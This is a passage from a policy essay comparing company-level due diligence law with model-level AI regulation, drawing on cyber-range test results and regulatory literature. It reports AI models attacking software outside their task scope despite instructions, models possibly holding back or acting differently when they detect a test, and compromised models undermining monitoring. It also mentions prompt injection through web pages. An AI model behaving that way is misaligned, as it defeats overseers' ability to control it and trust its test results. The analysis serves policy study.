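The developer in the earlier example finishes training a model on 1 March, uses it in-house and releases it on 1 June. Here the year is 2030 and the company is large enough for the directive to apply. In March its staff discover that the model can help a person with some laboratory training make a dangerous pathogen.

Article 7 would already require the company to have a due diligence policy, but the policy would not have to mention biological weapons or set a level of capability at which the company must add safeguards. A signatory's safety framework does set such a level under the Code of Practice. The company would have to consult its employees before adopting the policy, so the safety team would have a formal opportunity to object to a weak one. It would also have to update the policy after a significant change. A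 much more capable model would probably count, because the recitals to the original directive give the example of a new product, or a new way of making an existing one, with technology that could do more harm.

Next, the company would have to identify the hazard. It would start with a scoping exercise, using only information reasonably available to it, including its own test results and published research. It would then examine the most worrying areas in depth. According to the 2026 recitals, this assessment should establish the nature, causes, severity and likelihood of the harm. For a biological hazard, that would be difficult without testing the model. The AI Act explicitly requires an evaluation, but the directive doesn't require one or mention model testing. It also gives outside experts in biology no role and doesn't require the company to finish the assessment before 1 June.

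The wording of Article 8 is also a problem because it directs the company to areas where harm is "most likely to occur" *and* most severe. A biological attack would be extremely severe but may be very unlikely. A company that took the word "and" literally could exclude such an attack at the scoping stage and concentrate on more common problems. According to the recitals, the law doesn't punish a company for missing a harm if it took appropriate steps to look for it.

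That reading is probably too generous to the company. Appropriate measures have to reflect how severe a harm would be as well as how likely it is, and the duty to prevent harm covers impacts that the company "should have" identified. A developer could hardly escape that duty by choosing not to test for biological risks that its competitors routinely test for. But the directive doesn't settle how unlikely a catastrophe must be before a company can reasonably ignore it.

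If the company can't deal with all its problems at once, it has to rank them by severity and likelihood. Suppose it estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that its model will contribute to a million deaths from a pathogen over the next year, or 100 deaths in expectation. It also knows that a supplier is underpaying 3,000 people who label data. The company would surely put the pathogen first if it multiplied severity by likelihood, but it would put the data workers first if it started with the most likely harm. The directive has no formula for this, and estimates like the one for the pathogen are little better than guesses. A rich developer could probably work on both problems without ranking them.

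Under the recitals, though, a company shouldn't move a harm down its list because it has little influence over the partner involved, because its own part in the harm is small, or because nobody is likely to sue. So once the biological hazard is on the list, the developer can't give it a low priority just because somebody else would carry out the attack.

The company would then have to prevent the harm, or mitigate it if prevention isn't possible. It might have to write a prevention action plan with deadlines and indicators of progress. Article 10 also requires it, where relevant, to make necessary investments and change its business plan, its operations or how it designs and distributes products. For this model, the company could remove dangerous biology from the training data and retrain, add filters that block certain requests, limit some functions to vetted laboratories, protect the weights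 better or postpone the release.

The directive doesn't specify which of these is enough or how much risk may remain. One could argue that the company must not release the model at all, since it may settle for mitigation only if prevention isn't possible, and keeping the model in-house would prevent misuse by customers. The company would reply that appropriate measures have to be "reasonably available" to it, and that giving up its main product is not. The directive's explicit last resort, suspending a relationship or refusing new business, concerns business partners, and the directive has no matching rule for a company whose own product is the danger.

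The uncertainty about customers also matters here. Between March and June, the main threats are that employees misuse the model or thieves steal it, and both fall fairly clearly within the company's own operations. After 1 June the main threat may be malicious customers, and on the narrower reading the directive would not require the company to stop them. The AI Act works in almost the opposite way, since its duties are certain from the release but disputed before it.

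If somebody used the model to attempt an attack and the directive covered the harm, Article 11 would require the company to end or minimise that harm. The company could close the user's account or withdraw the model from its API, but it could do little about weights that had already been downloaded. It would also have to provide a remedy if it had caused the harm, alone or jointly with a partner. The directive describes a remedy as restoring people, as nearly as possible, to their situation before the harm, which for people who had died could only mean paying their families.

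Before any of this, outsiders might warn the company. People with reasonable grounds to think that a harm may affect them, or their legitimate representatives, can complain. With a pandemic pathogen, that might be almost anyone. An employee or a biologist who only had information could use the separate channel for tips. If a complaint is well founded, the law treats the company as having identified the harm, and the company has to act. It must also give the complainant reasons for its decision. Article 14 sets no deadline for this decision, so a complaint made in April could still be unanswered at the release.

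The amended Article 15 requires companies to monitor harms through a new assessment at least every five years, whereas the original recitals called for one at least every 12 months. Five years is a very long interval for AI, since ChatGPT was little more than three years old when legislators adopted it. A company also has to reassess after a significant change, or when it has reasonable grounds to believe that new risks have arisen. Those conditions would matter far more than the five-year limit for a company that keeps releasing new models.

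The public report would come last. If the company's financial year followed the calendar year, its statement for 2030 would be due by the end of 2031, up to 19 months after the model's release. Companies that already publish sustainability reports under EU accounting law don't need a separate statement. The Commission has until 31 March 2029 to decide exactly what the statements must contain, and the directive itself doesn't require them to include the results of model tests.

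### Who would enforce these duties

Under the amended European Union directive, each member state appoints a supervisory authority to enforce the rules. An EU company answers to the authority in the member state where it has its registered office, and a non-EU company to the one where it has a branch. A non-EU company with no branch, or with branches in several member states, answers to the authority where it earns most of its EU turnover. Different AI developers could therefore have different supervisors, whereas the AI Office supervises all of them under the AI Act. The directive requires the national authorities to have adequate resources, but it does not require them to have staff who understand AI.

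The authorities' powers would in some respects be greater than the AI Office's. They can carry out inspections, without warning if a warning would defeat the purpose, and order a company to stop breaking the law. They can also take interim measures if there is an "imminent risk of severe and irreparable harm". An authority could perhaps use interim measures to delay the release of the model in the example. But the directive doesn't define "imminent", and the company would argue that a capability found in a test is several steps away from an attack.

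Member states must set the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, the same percentage as in the AI Act. If the problem can be fixed, the authority must first give the company time to fix it, but may still fine the company afterwards.

The 2026 amendments removed the EU's own rule on when victims can sue. National law will now determine whether a company is liable for failing to do due diligence. If it is, victims are entitled to full compensation but not to punitive damages. After a catastrophe, full compensation might well exceed everything the company owned.

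The Commission must publish general guidelines by 26 July 2027, including on risks from particular products and services. The guidelines could clarify whether releasing a dangerous model counts as part of a developer's own operations, though only a court could settle this. The Commission must also write guidance for particular sectors, where it could address AI developers directly, but the amended directive sets no deadline for the sector guidance.

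## Why might rules tied to a specific model work better?

The basic argument for model-level rules is that if a catastrophe depends on what a particular model can do, the law should require someone to test the model, and should let a regulator act on the results before many people can use it. The AI Act requires such testing, whereas the CSDDD doesn't mention it.

### Measuring what a model can do

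On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the results of a hacking test called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built it with an American security company, SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its security. The corporate, management and research parts of the network had separate account systems. AISI also signed or encrypted the internal traffic, set aside a special workstation for administrators and installed software to detect attacks on individual computers. Unlike in its earlier tests, AISI did not plant a way in.

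Each model started without login details on a computer that could reach the network. It had to recover the password hash (a scrambled version of the password) of the main administrator account in the research part of the network, which would give it control of the Windows systems there. AISI gave it only that objective.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
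| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The samples are small, but if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below about 78%, it would succeed twelve times in a row less than one time in twenty.

All three models came from OpenAI, and GPT-5.6 Sol was only a few months old. Inspecting OpenAI's management would have produced one verdict on the company and given a regulator little idea that two of its models could do this and the third could not. That is the best reason to think model-level rules are more precise.

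A law could also attach duties to a result like this one, much as OpenAI already does in its own safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy comes close to testing this ability.

The test could not show what would happen after release. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public models, but a real attacker would have to get past them. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and no security team was watching it. An important Windows defence was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services from the start, which AISI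 called "a position of assumed compromise", as quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A real attacker would first have to gain that access.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also saw no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

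The results may also understate the danger. AISI described them as showing the models' minimum capabilities, and the models might do better with improved supporting software or more computing power. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an earlier AISI paper, found that seven models improved steadily each time the computing power they could use during the attack was multiplied by a fixed factor, with no sign of levelling off. A model's test score therefore depends on how much computing power it was allowed to use, and a legal threshold would have to specify that amount.

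The law would also have to specify the target. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that its tests of the model found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". AISI later found that the same model broke into AISI's hardened network in every completed run. The two findings are compatible because the targets differed, but if the law only said "hardened", a developer and a regulator could each pick the finding they preferred.

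Dangerous capabilities also do not always lead to harm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* cites sceptics who noted that GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, and that no catastrophe followed its launch. This is a fair point about forecasts of immediate disaster, but a weaker argument against regulating capability, because a legislature that waits for harm acts too late to prevent it.

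A sensible regulator would want to test the model once without safeguards, to learn what a thief could do with it, and once in the version that customers will use. The second test has its own difficulties. The consultancy Booz Allen concluded that a model's guardrails work differently in different settings, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*.

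### What a regulator can withhold

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released it in the middle of the month, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The public learned the results about two weeks after the release. AISI tests OpenAI's models under a voluntary agreement, described in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release systems whose risks they couldn't control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, replied that his announcement contained "no new regulatory power", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

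A model-level law could give a regulator bargaining power by letting it refuse a release, which is a definite event that a company badly wants. Under a due diligence rule, a supervisor can inspect the company at any time, but nothing the company wants depends on passing the inspection.

The strictest version is approval regulation, which governments use for medicines. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define it as a system in which the regulator makes a company run tests and then uses the data to decide whether the company may go ahead. (The FDA is the American agency that approves medicines.) A drug company tests a new molecule on animals, then usually on healthy volunteers, then on patients. It submits the evidence in a very large dossier and can't sell the drug until the regulator agrees.

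Testing and the veto strengthen each other. The regulator can insist on good tests because it needs the results to make its decision, and companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator is usually harder to satisfy than they are. Companies also have a reason to behave well over time. A drug company makes most of its profit from new products, so it will soon need the regulator's goodwill again. AI developers release new models far more often than drug companies release new drugs, so this incentive might be stronger for them.

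Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that make the system work for medicines and argue that frontier AI doesn't yet meet several of them well.

| What approval needs | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear thing to approve | A molecule | A model whose risk can change after fine-tuning or when somebody adds new software |
| Known companies | Patents and high costs make developers easy to identify | The original developers are mostly known, but many others modify and deploy their models |
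| Tests that measure the risk | Known harms, such as liver damage, in samples large enough for statistics | Some harms have no reliable probability, and nobody has thought of others |
| Testing that outsiders can see | Registered trials involving hospitals and outside scientists | Tests mostly inside companies, with patchy documentation |
| Development that is hard to hide | Insurers and doctors deal mainly in recognised drugs | Data centres may notice large training runs, but small or foreign projects are harder to detect |
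| A supportive industry and professions | A manageable number of companies, and doctors who control prescriptions | Few leading developers for now, but immature professional and liability rules |

Some of these gaps have narrowed since 2024. The Commission's guidelines now specify when a company that alters a model becomes responsible for it, and governments have testers who can run something as elaborate as Zero Energy. There has been much less progress on measuring risk, which Carpenter and Ezell count, along with enforcement, as one of the two greatest obstacles. In a drug trial, researchers can count cases of liver damage among thousands of patients. AISI could repeat a simulated attack twelve times, but nobody can run a trial to find out how often a released model leads to a disaster.

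Testers also tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. A regulator could test a model carefully, miss the danger that mattered, and approve it, which might falsely reassure people.

An abandoned drug poses little danger on a shelf, but an unreleased AI model can still be dangerous because thieves can copy its weights. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether governments should require approval for some training runs as well as for releases.

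Even so, experience with medicines supports one part of the argument quite strongly. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the follow-up research that companies promised when the FDA approved their drugs in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments. The FDA seems to have had much less influence over companies once it had approved their drugs.

US drug regulation grew stricter in stages. A 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s, and companies didn't have to prove that a drug worked until 1962. AI regulation could also start with light requirements. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes that developers register their most advanced models before deploying them in a country. They would tell the government in confidence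 how they trained a model, what tests they ran and what they know about its dangers, but they wouldn't have to pass any test.

Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model. If a serious danger emerged, the government could suspend the registration, and lawful businesses would have to stop using the model. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch". It is attractive because the regulator could withhold registration before anyone agrees on how to prove that a model is safe. It would work well for a model behind an API, but a criminal who had already downloaded the weights would ignore it.

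Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge a drawback of starting with light regulation. Drug law improved partly because disasters prompted reform, but a society might not recover from the AI disaster that would prompt stricter rules.

### A dangerous model from a small company

A company with 200 employees and modest revenue would have no duties of its own under the CSDDD, even if it trained a model that could help people make biological weapons. Article 55 of the AI Act has no exemption for small companies, so its duties would apply if the model were in the systemic-risk class. This seems right for catastrophic risk, since the harm from an attack doesn't depend on how many people the developer employs.

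The argument will matter more if dangerous capabilities spread. Haigh estimates that during 2027, models with publicly available weights will match the hacking ability seen in Zero Energy. AISI has found that such models trail the frontier on cyber tasks by less than the six to ten months it measured in 2025, though it cautions that this result doesn't predict whether they will match more recent jumps at the frontier. Haigh's estimate and AISI's finding both make it less likely that a few giants will remain the only companies with models this capable, though neither is about company size.

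A model-level rule covers dangerous models only if its trigger identifies them, and training compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. Small developers may also be less able to comply. Carpenter and Ezell expect them to have fewer resources for rigorous testing and reporting, and regulators would have trouble keeping track of many small laboratories.

Public testing could reduce the burden on small companies. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra typically cost $168. Designing the test accounts for most of the expense, so it makes little sense for every small company to design its own. If a company still couldn't afford adequate safeguards, perhaps it shouldn't release the model.

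### Specific tests and general principles

If a law required every developer to run a named test before release and send the results to a regulator, the regulator could prove a violation just by showing that the results never arrived. Under the CSDDD, an authority would have to show that the company's measures were not "appropriate", and the company could dispute every part of that definition.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a choice between specific rules and high-level principles. "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is a principle, while a requirement to evaluate a model under a set protocol is a rule. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier and cheaper to enforce. Principles are more adaptable and suit a regulator that doesn't yet know exactly what companies should do.

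The choice between specific and vague rules is separate from the choice between regulating models and regulating companies, which weakens the argument somewhat. Article 55 is a model-level duty but is nearly as vague as the CSDDD, and a company-level law could be very specific, for example by requiring a risk committee on the board. Model-level law still has a fair argument in its favor, because models lend themselves to specific tests. Two teams can run the same test on the same weights and compare their results, whereas inspectors could easily disagree about whether a company has a healthy culture.

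The usual objection is that detailed rules go out of date, and AISI's experience supports this. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy test. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said afterwards that AISI had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer". A legal threshold based on that prediction would have failed within the year.

The next tests will be harder to build. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) concludes that useful assessments probably now need human defenders who try to detect and stop the attack. Such tests cost much more. Their results also depend on the defenders' skill, which would make models harder to compare, and comparability was one of the main attractions of a specific test.

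Detailed rules can also encourage box-ticking, in which a company passes the required test and does no further checks. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, closely watching how companies apply them, urgently building up regulators' expertise, and adding more rules later. They assume, among other things, that regulators have limited expertise and are better at judging companies' practices than at writing detailed rules.

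These assumptions now look weaker for hacking, where AISI has built a series of tests, than for loss of control. A law could reasonably require testing of the most advanced models while letting a technical body change the tests without new legislation. But developers would then have less notice of what they had to pass.

### A rare catastrophe among many ordinary harms

General due diligence law requires a company to look for many kinds of harm, from underpaid data workers to polluted rivers. An AI catastrophe might get less attention than it deserves, partly because organisations learn from problems they can see. Underpaid workers complain every month, and an auditor can count them. A company whose model had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year could ignore the danger completely and still have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. During that time, its managers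 would see no sign that they had neglected anything.

Limited expertise could also make company-level supervision worse. A good factory inspector may know nothing about pathogens, and the same is true of the officials who supervise an AI company. A model-level law avoids some of the competition for officials' attention because it requires an evaluation of the model regardless of how many labour complaints are waiting.

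The argument that catastrophic risk would get less attention under the CSDDD is plausible but untested, because no developer has yet carried out due diligence under the directive. A large developer could hire separate teams for suppliers and for biological risk, and the directive ranks harms by severity as well as likelihood.

The dilution objection applies mainly to general due diligence, and much less to company-level rules as such. A law could place duties on the whole company and still cover only catastrophic risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal for regulating frontier developers, for example, would not require companies to inspect cobalt mines in their supply chains.

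Model-level regulators can lose focus too, as the AI Office's early attention to summaries of training data suggests.

### Models that change, and models that notice a test

A test result applies to the version tested, and developers keep changing their models. In spring 2026, about a month after Claude Mythos Preview launched, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the weights). The checkpoint solved a simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and one on an industrial control system in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* notes that the earlier version had never solved the industrial attack. A regulator relying on the earlier result would have underestimated the newer version, which had the same name.

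The natural reply is to test again after significant changes, and at intervals even without them, because users may find better ways to run the same model. Drug regulators can likewise order further studies, change a drug's label or withdraw the drug after approving it. This reply is less convincing for open-weight models, because strangers can fine-tune them without any regulator hearing about it. Testers can try the most likely modifications before release, but not every possible one.

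Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. In September 2026 AISI reported on simulations in which GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside the scope of its task. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. AISI said the main limitation was that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and acted differently. Its behavior in the real world could therefore be better or worse than in the simulations.

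This problem affects some tests much more than others. A model can't fake a successful break-in, so Zero Energy remains good evidence of what the Astra models can do. A failure is weaker evidence, because a model could in principle hold back. Tests of what a model *chooses* to do are the least reliable, since its behaviour, good or bad, might depend on a belief that nothing is at stake.

AISI builds tests from real incidents, which it considers a valuable way to find related failures, but it admits that spotting new kinds of failure remains an open problem. Model-level rules are therefore easier to justify when they concern dangerous capabilities than when they depend on showing that a model will behave well, though some hazards will not show up in any test of a model.

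### Could the regulator block useful applications?

Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the proposal to regulate frontier developers as companies, raised a political objection in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* (2024). He assumed that AI would threaten powerful groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that these groups would put political pressure on regulators. He then imagined working at the new agency proposed in the version of SB 1047 he was discussing.

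If catastrophes are rare, the agency has little to do and wants to prove its worth. Meanwhile, parents start teaching their children at home with AI, and teachers' unions object. The agency has no authority over education, but the tutoring runs on the same general-purpose models it regulates for catastrophic risk. Under pressure from legislators, it re-examines a developer's safety paperwork and finds that the developer hasn't given "reasonable" assurance. A subpoena or lawsuit follows, and legislators reward the agency with more staff and wider powers. Ball thought that such a regulator "almost guarantees" that many useful applications will suffer in the long run.

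The mechanism is believable, especially where the legal standard is vague, but a hypothetical story isn't enough to justify "almost guarantees". Part of Ball's argument also depended on the draft bill, which he said let the agency lower the compute threshold for fine-tuned models at will, with no minimum cost to protect small projects. The bill the legislature passed covered a fine-tuned model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

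A reader of Ball's essay shared his concerns but drew a different conclusion. If no agency exists when a scandal breaks, politicians will write a law in a panic, and it may well be broader and worse. Ball's reasoning also applies to a regulator of companies, which would face the same unions and might have more ways to pressure a developer.

Ball's objection is strongest against the power to stop a release or suspend a model, which is also what makes model-level law attractive. An agency that can suspend a model used by thousands of businesses is very useful to anyone who wants to slow AI down in their own profession. An agency that only receives test results is much less useful to them, but it also can't stop a dangerous model. A legislature could try to keep the power and limit its abuse by listing the catastrophic harms that justify a refusal and letting developers appeal to a court. That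 would restrain the agency, but a later legislature could still add to the list, which is roughly what he expects to happen.

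## Which risks come from the company rather than from one model?

A regulator that tests a model learns little about how the developer guards its research, hires its staff or makes its decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that much of the danger comes from there. They call the model a "leaky abstraction" for the risks of frontier AI. (They also reject training compute as a trigger, but a legislature could disagree with them about that and still accept this argument.)

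### The cases against the model

Suppose a developer discovers a much better way to train AI and guards it carelessly. A foreign government steals the method and builds powerful models of its own. The developer's existing models might be harmless, so testing them would not reveal this risk.

A developer might also hire someone without vetting them properly, and that person might sabotage the internal systems that keep its work safe. Or the developer might secretly abolish a safeguard against such failures, like a committee that had to approve risky projects. No feature of any model causes these problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that rules about how a developer handles its models "will not address any such failure mode".

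Their other two cases do involve models, but testing models one at a time would miss the danger. Developers are learning to split a hard task into simpler ones and give each to a separate AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself. Dozens or hundreds of small, cheap models might work on a problem in parallel. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume such a group is less dangerous than one large model just because each model in it took less computation to train.

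In the last case, a developer owns two models. One is a powerful autonomous agent that lacks secret data about biological weapons. The other is much weaker but has some of that data. Each might pass a safety test on its own, but the agent could get this data from the weaker model.

A fault in one place can also spread through the company. A developer might use a model with hidden bad aims to train its next models, update its old ones or watch for intruders. An insider might take over the company's process for detecting worrying behaviour in its models. That risk is a serious problem for model-level law, which mostly relies on tests the developer runs itself. If somebody had tampered with the tests, the company's reports would be wrong even if it filed them all on time and in good faith.

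Ball and Ramakrishnan also think that company-level law avoids the question of when an altered model becomes a new one. If every small change counts as a new model, the burden is absurd, but looser criteria may miss a change that matters. They suggest requiring a developer to disclose at regular intervals whether it has found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it is training, storing or deploying. Between these disclosures, it would also report any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious added risk, however the company labels it.

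The EU has a similar solution that starts from the model. Under the safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories update a Model Report when the model's capabilities change materially, including through new tools or more computation during use. They also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Both approaches still require someone to decide which changes are big enough to report.

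### How capability rises without a new model

The Code mentions tools and computation because a model can become more capable without being retrained. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call such improvements "non-model gains" in *Position*. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, which almost any law on frontier developers would cover. They describe three kinds of gain that already exist.

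Inference gain comes from giving the same model more computation during use, for example by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. With one such technique, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model, performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes).

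Systems gain comes from what people build around a model, such as tools, elaborate prompts and software that coordinates several agents. Engineers call this surrounding software a scaffold. Google's Big Sleep combined a model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to find a zero-day, a software flaw that defenders don't yet know about. Outsiders can build scaffolds too. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and used it for espionage.

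Asset gain comes from combining a model with something few people have, such as classified data on pathogens or a collection of undisclosed software flaws. This gain is very hard to estimate because the people who could measure it keep their assets secret. Goemans and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialised data improved performance as much as increasing training compute a thousandfold would.

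All of this makes tests before release less reliable. A developer can test its model with obvious tools and plenty of computing power, but it can't try every scaffold that other people will invent, and it can't test with a government's secret information. A good scaffold usually costs far less than training a model, and it spreads freely once people know how to build it. The problem could grow if models start to learn continually from use, because their weights would change after the test. It could also grow if people put models in robots, or if so many agents interact that one failure sets off others.

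Model-level testing can adapt to some extent. Testers can ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than look for the absolute limit of what it can do. This question is more useful, but the answer still depends on how well testers imagine the attacker.

One could object that the model still matters most, since Big Sleep and similar systems mostly used models at or near the frontier, and the model limited what the scaffold could achieve. Goemans and colleagues largely accept this, but reply that cheap improvements let more people reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the highest level still depends on the best models. They therefore propose adding to model-level rules rather than replacing them. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a similar position in the wider literature, that training compute remains useful for a first screening but the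 law also needs rules on how people run models.

Non-model gains show that testing a model alone can miss a danger, but they give only limited support for regulating companies, because many of the gains happen outside the developer. A company-level law could require, to take two examples from Goemans and colleagues, extra review before a developer offers a model with much longer reasoning, or an evaluation before it releases a powerful new scaffold. No such law could make the developer foresee everything that a foreign state's hackers will build. Goemans and colleagues therefore also discuss duties for firms that build powerful systems on other people's models, technical controls on agents, monitoring by cloud providers, and measures to help society withstand an attack.

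### Is an AI developer like a bank?

Ball and Ramakrishnan take finance as their main precedent. Once a drug company has shipped a pill, little the company does afterwards can make the pill more dangerous. By contrast, a bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. They think a widely used AI system is more like the bank's product. Users keep looking for ways around its safeguards, attackers hide instructions in web pages that an agent will read, and somebody may have planted harmful material in its training data. Such an attack could disrupt thousands of businesses at once, even if the model had none of the dangerous capabilities a regulator would test for.

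The comparison fits a model behind an API much better than one whose weights are public. The developer of a public model can't protect users continuously, because users run their own copies. In that respect the model resembles the pill, except that users can also alter it.

Financial regulators have argued for years about when to regulate a firm and when to regulate one of its activities. Three economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, have proposed classifying a rule by what it constrains (Borio, Claessens and Tarashev, 2022, *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*). An activity-based rule, such as a limit on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house, constrains one activity in isolation. An entity-based rule constrains a combination of activities within a firm. A bank's minimum capital requirement is entity-based because it ties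 how the bank funds itself to how risky its lending is.

They consider activity-based rules better when two conditions hold: the failure of the activity itself, rather than of the firms that perform it, could cause a crisis, and regulators can control the activity effectively without considering the rest of the firm. Regulators need entity-based rules when the danger comes from a combination of activities. This is often the case in banking, because banks take deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lend the money out for years.

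Releasing a model that could help people make a pathogen could lead to a catastrophe even if the developer is rich and well run. A regulator can test the model and require safeguards before its release without examining the developer's other business. Both conditions hold, so the criterion favours a rule about the release, which in practice means a rule about the model.

Suppose the developer uses one of its models to write training code, check the next model for dangerous behaviour and guard the computers that store both. An inspector could examine each activity separately and find nothing alarming, but a hidden flaw in that model might compromise all three. By the criterion, a company-level rule is better suited to this risk, such as a limit on how far a model may supervise its own work.

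The criterion supports Ball and Ramakrishnan less in the case of the stolen secret. Guarding secrets is one activity, and a regulator could set a security standard for it without considering how the company sells its models. Much the same is true of vetting staff. Borio and colleagues would probably call such rules activity-based, while American writers on AI would call them entity-based because they don't concern a particular model. So a legislature could get much of what Ball and Ramakrishnan want from separate rules on security and hiring, without appointing a supervisor for the whole company.

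AI developers also differ from banks in two ways. A bank does most of its damage when it fails, but an AI developer could cause a catastrophe while it is profitable. Borio and colleagues do define failure broadly, to include any disruption of a firm's functioning that may threaten financial stability. Bank supervisors can also express much of the danger as a ratio of capital to assets, while nobody has a comparable number for how safely an AI developer combines its models.

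Large technology companies that offer payments or loans may be a closer parallel, because they also combine many different businesses. Borio and colleagues say activity-based rules are a natural starting point for these companies but generally won't be enough, since the failure of one company could disrupt many services. *Fintech regulation* (2021), a paper from the same institution, also finds a strong case for relying more on entity-based rules, including for big technology companies.

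Borio and colleagues suggest that these companies may need to put their financial activities into separate legal entities, so that financial rules don't spread to the rest of the business. A company like Google could similarly keep its frontier AI work in a subsidiary, and a law could apply only to the subsidiary. But the separation would be hard to maintain if the rest of the company relied on the subsidiary's models every day.

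A diagram from the International Monetary Fund (IMF 2014) shows how each kind of rule can miss a risk. If a law covers only one type of firm, a risky activity can move to another type. If it covers only one activity, firms can move to a different one. In AI, a law that covers only large developers would miss a dangerous model from a small company, while a law about large training runs would miss capability that comes from scaffolds or longer reasoning. Borio and colleagues recommend a "belt-and-braces approach" that uses both kinds of rule, as bank regulators do when they combine mortgage limits with capital requirements. The diagram is a good argument for using both, provided the two rules don't have the same gap.

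### How much could a broader model-level law cover?

Ball and Ramakrishnan's cases are most damaging to a law that only requires testing individual models. The AI Act is broader, and the voluntary Code is broader still.

The two cases about combinations of models mostly require better tests. If the agents are all copies of one model in the systemic-risk class, the provider should already consider how they work together. The recitals of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* extend risk assessment to the surrounding software and the computing power available during use, as far as the provider can reasonably foresee them. If every agent is a small model outside the class, the provider has no Article 55 duties unless the Commission designates one of the models. A legislature could close that gap by requiring tests of whole systems, without adding duties about how the company is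 managed.

The agent is the developer's most powerful model, so it would very probably be in the class. The biology model could well count as one of the additional tools that require an updated Model Report. The Code also lets a signatory write a single report for several models if assessing one makes no sense without the others. A careful signatory would probably test the two models together, but a less careful one might not think of it unless the law imposed a company-level duty to keep a list of every model the company owned and consider how they might interact.

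Company-level law would also fail if the agent belonged to one company and the biology model to another. Neither company would find the danger, however thoroughly it examined its own models, but an outside tester with access to both models might.

The theft of secrets is harder for a model-level law to cover. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 115* page, a provider could meet its cybersecurity duty partly by securing "algorithms", servers and data sets, as well as the weights. That probably includes a training method the developer has already used for a covered model. But recitals aren't binding, and the duty exists only to protect such a model. A method that nobody has used yet isn't part of any model, even though a foreign government might value it more than the current weights.

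Under the Code, Model Reports to the AI Office must also cover developments that materially change the risks, such as a new architecture that clearly improves on the state of the art. The Office might therefore learn that a valuable secret exists, but that would not protect the secret. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a legislature could solve this by listing the dangerous algorithms and regulating them directly, because nobody can describe them well in advance and a good description might itself reveal something to an adversary.

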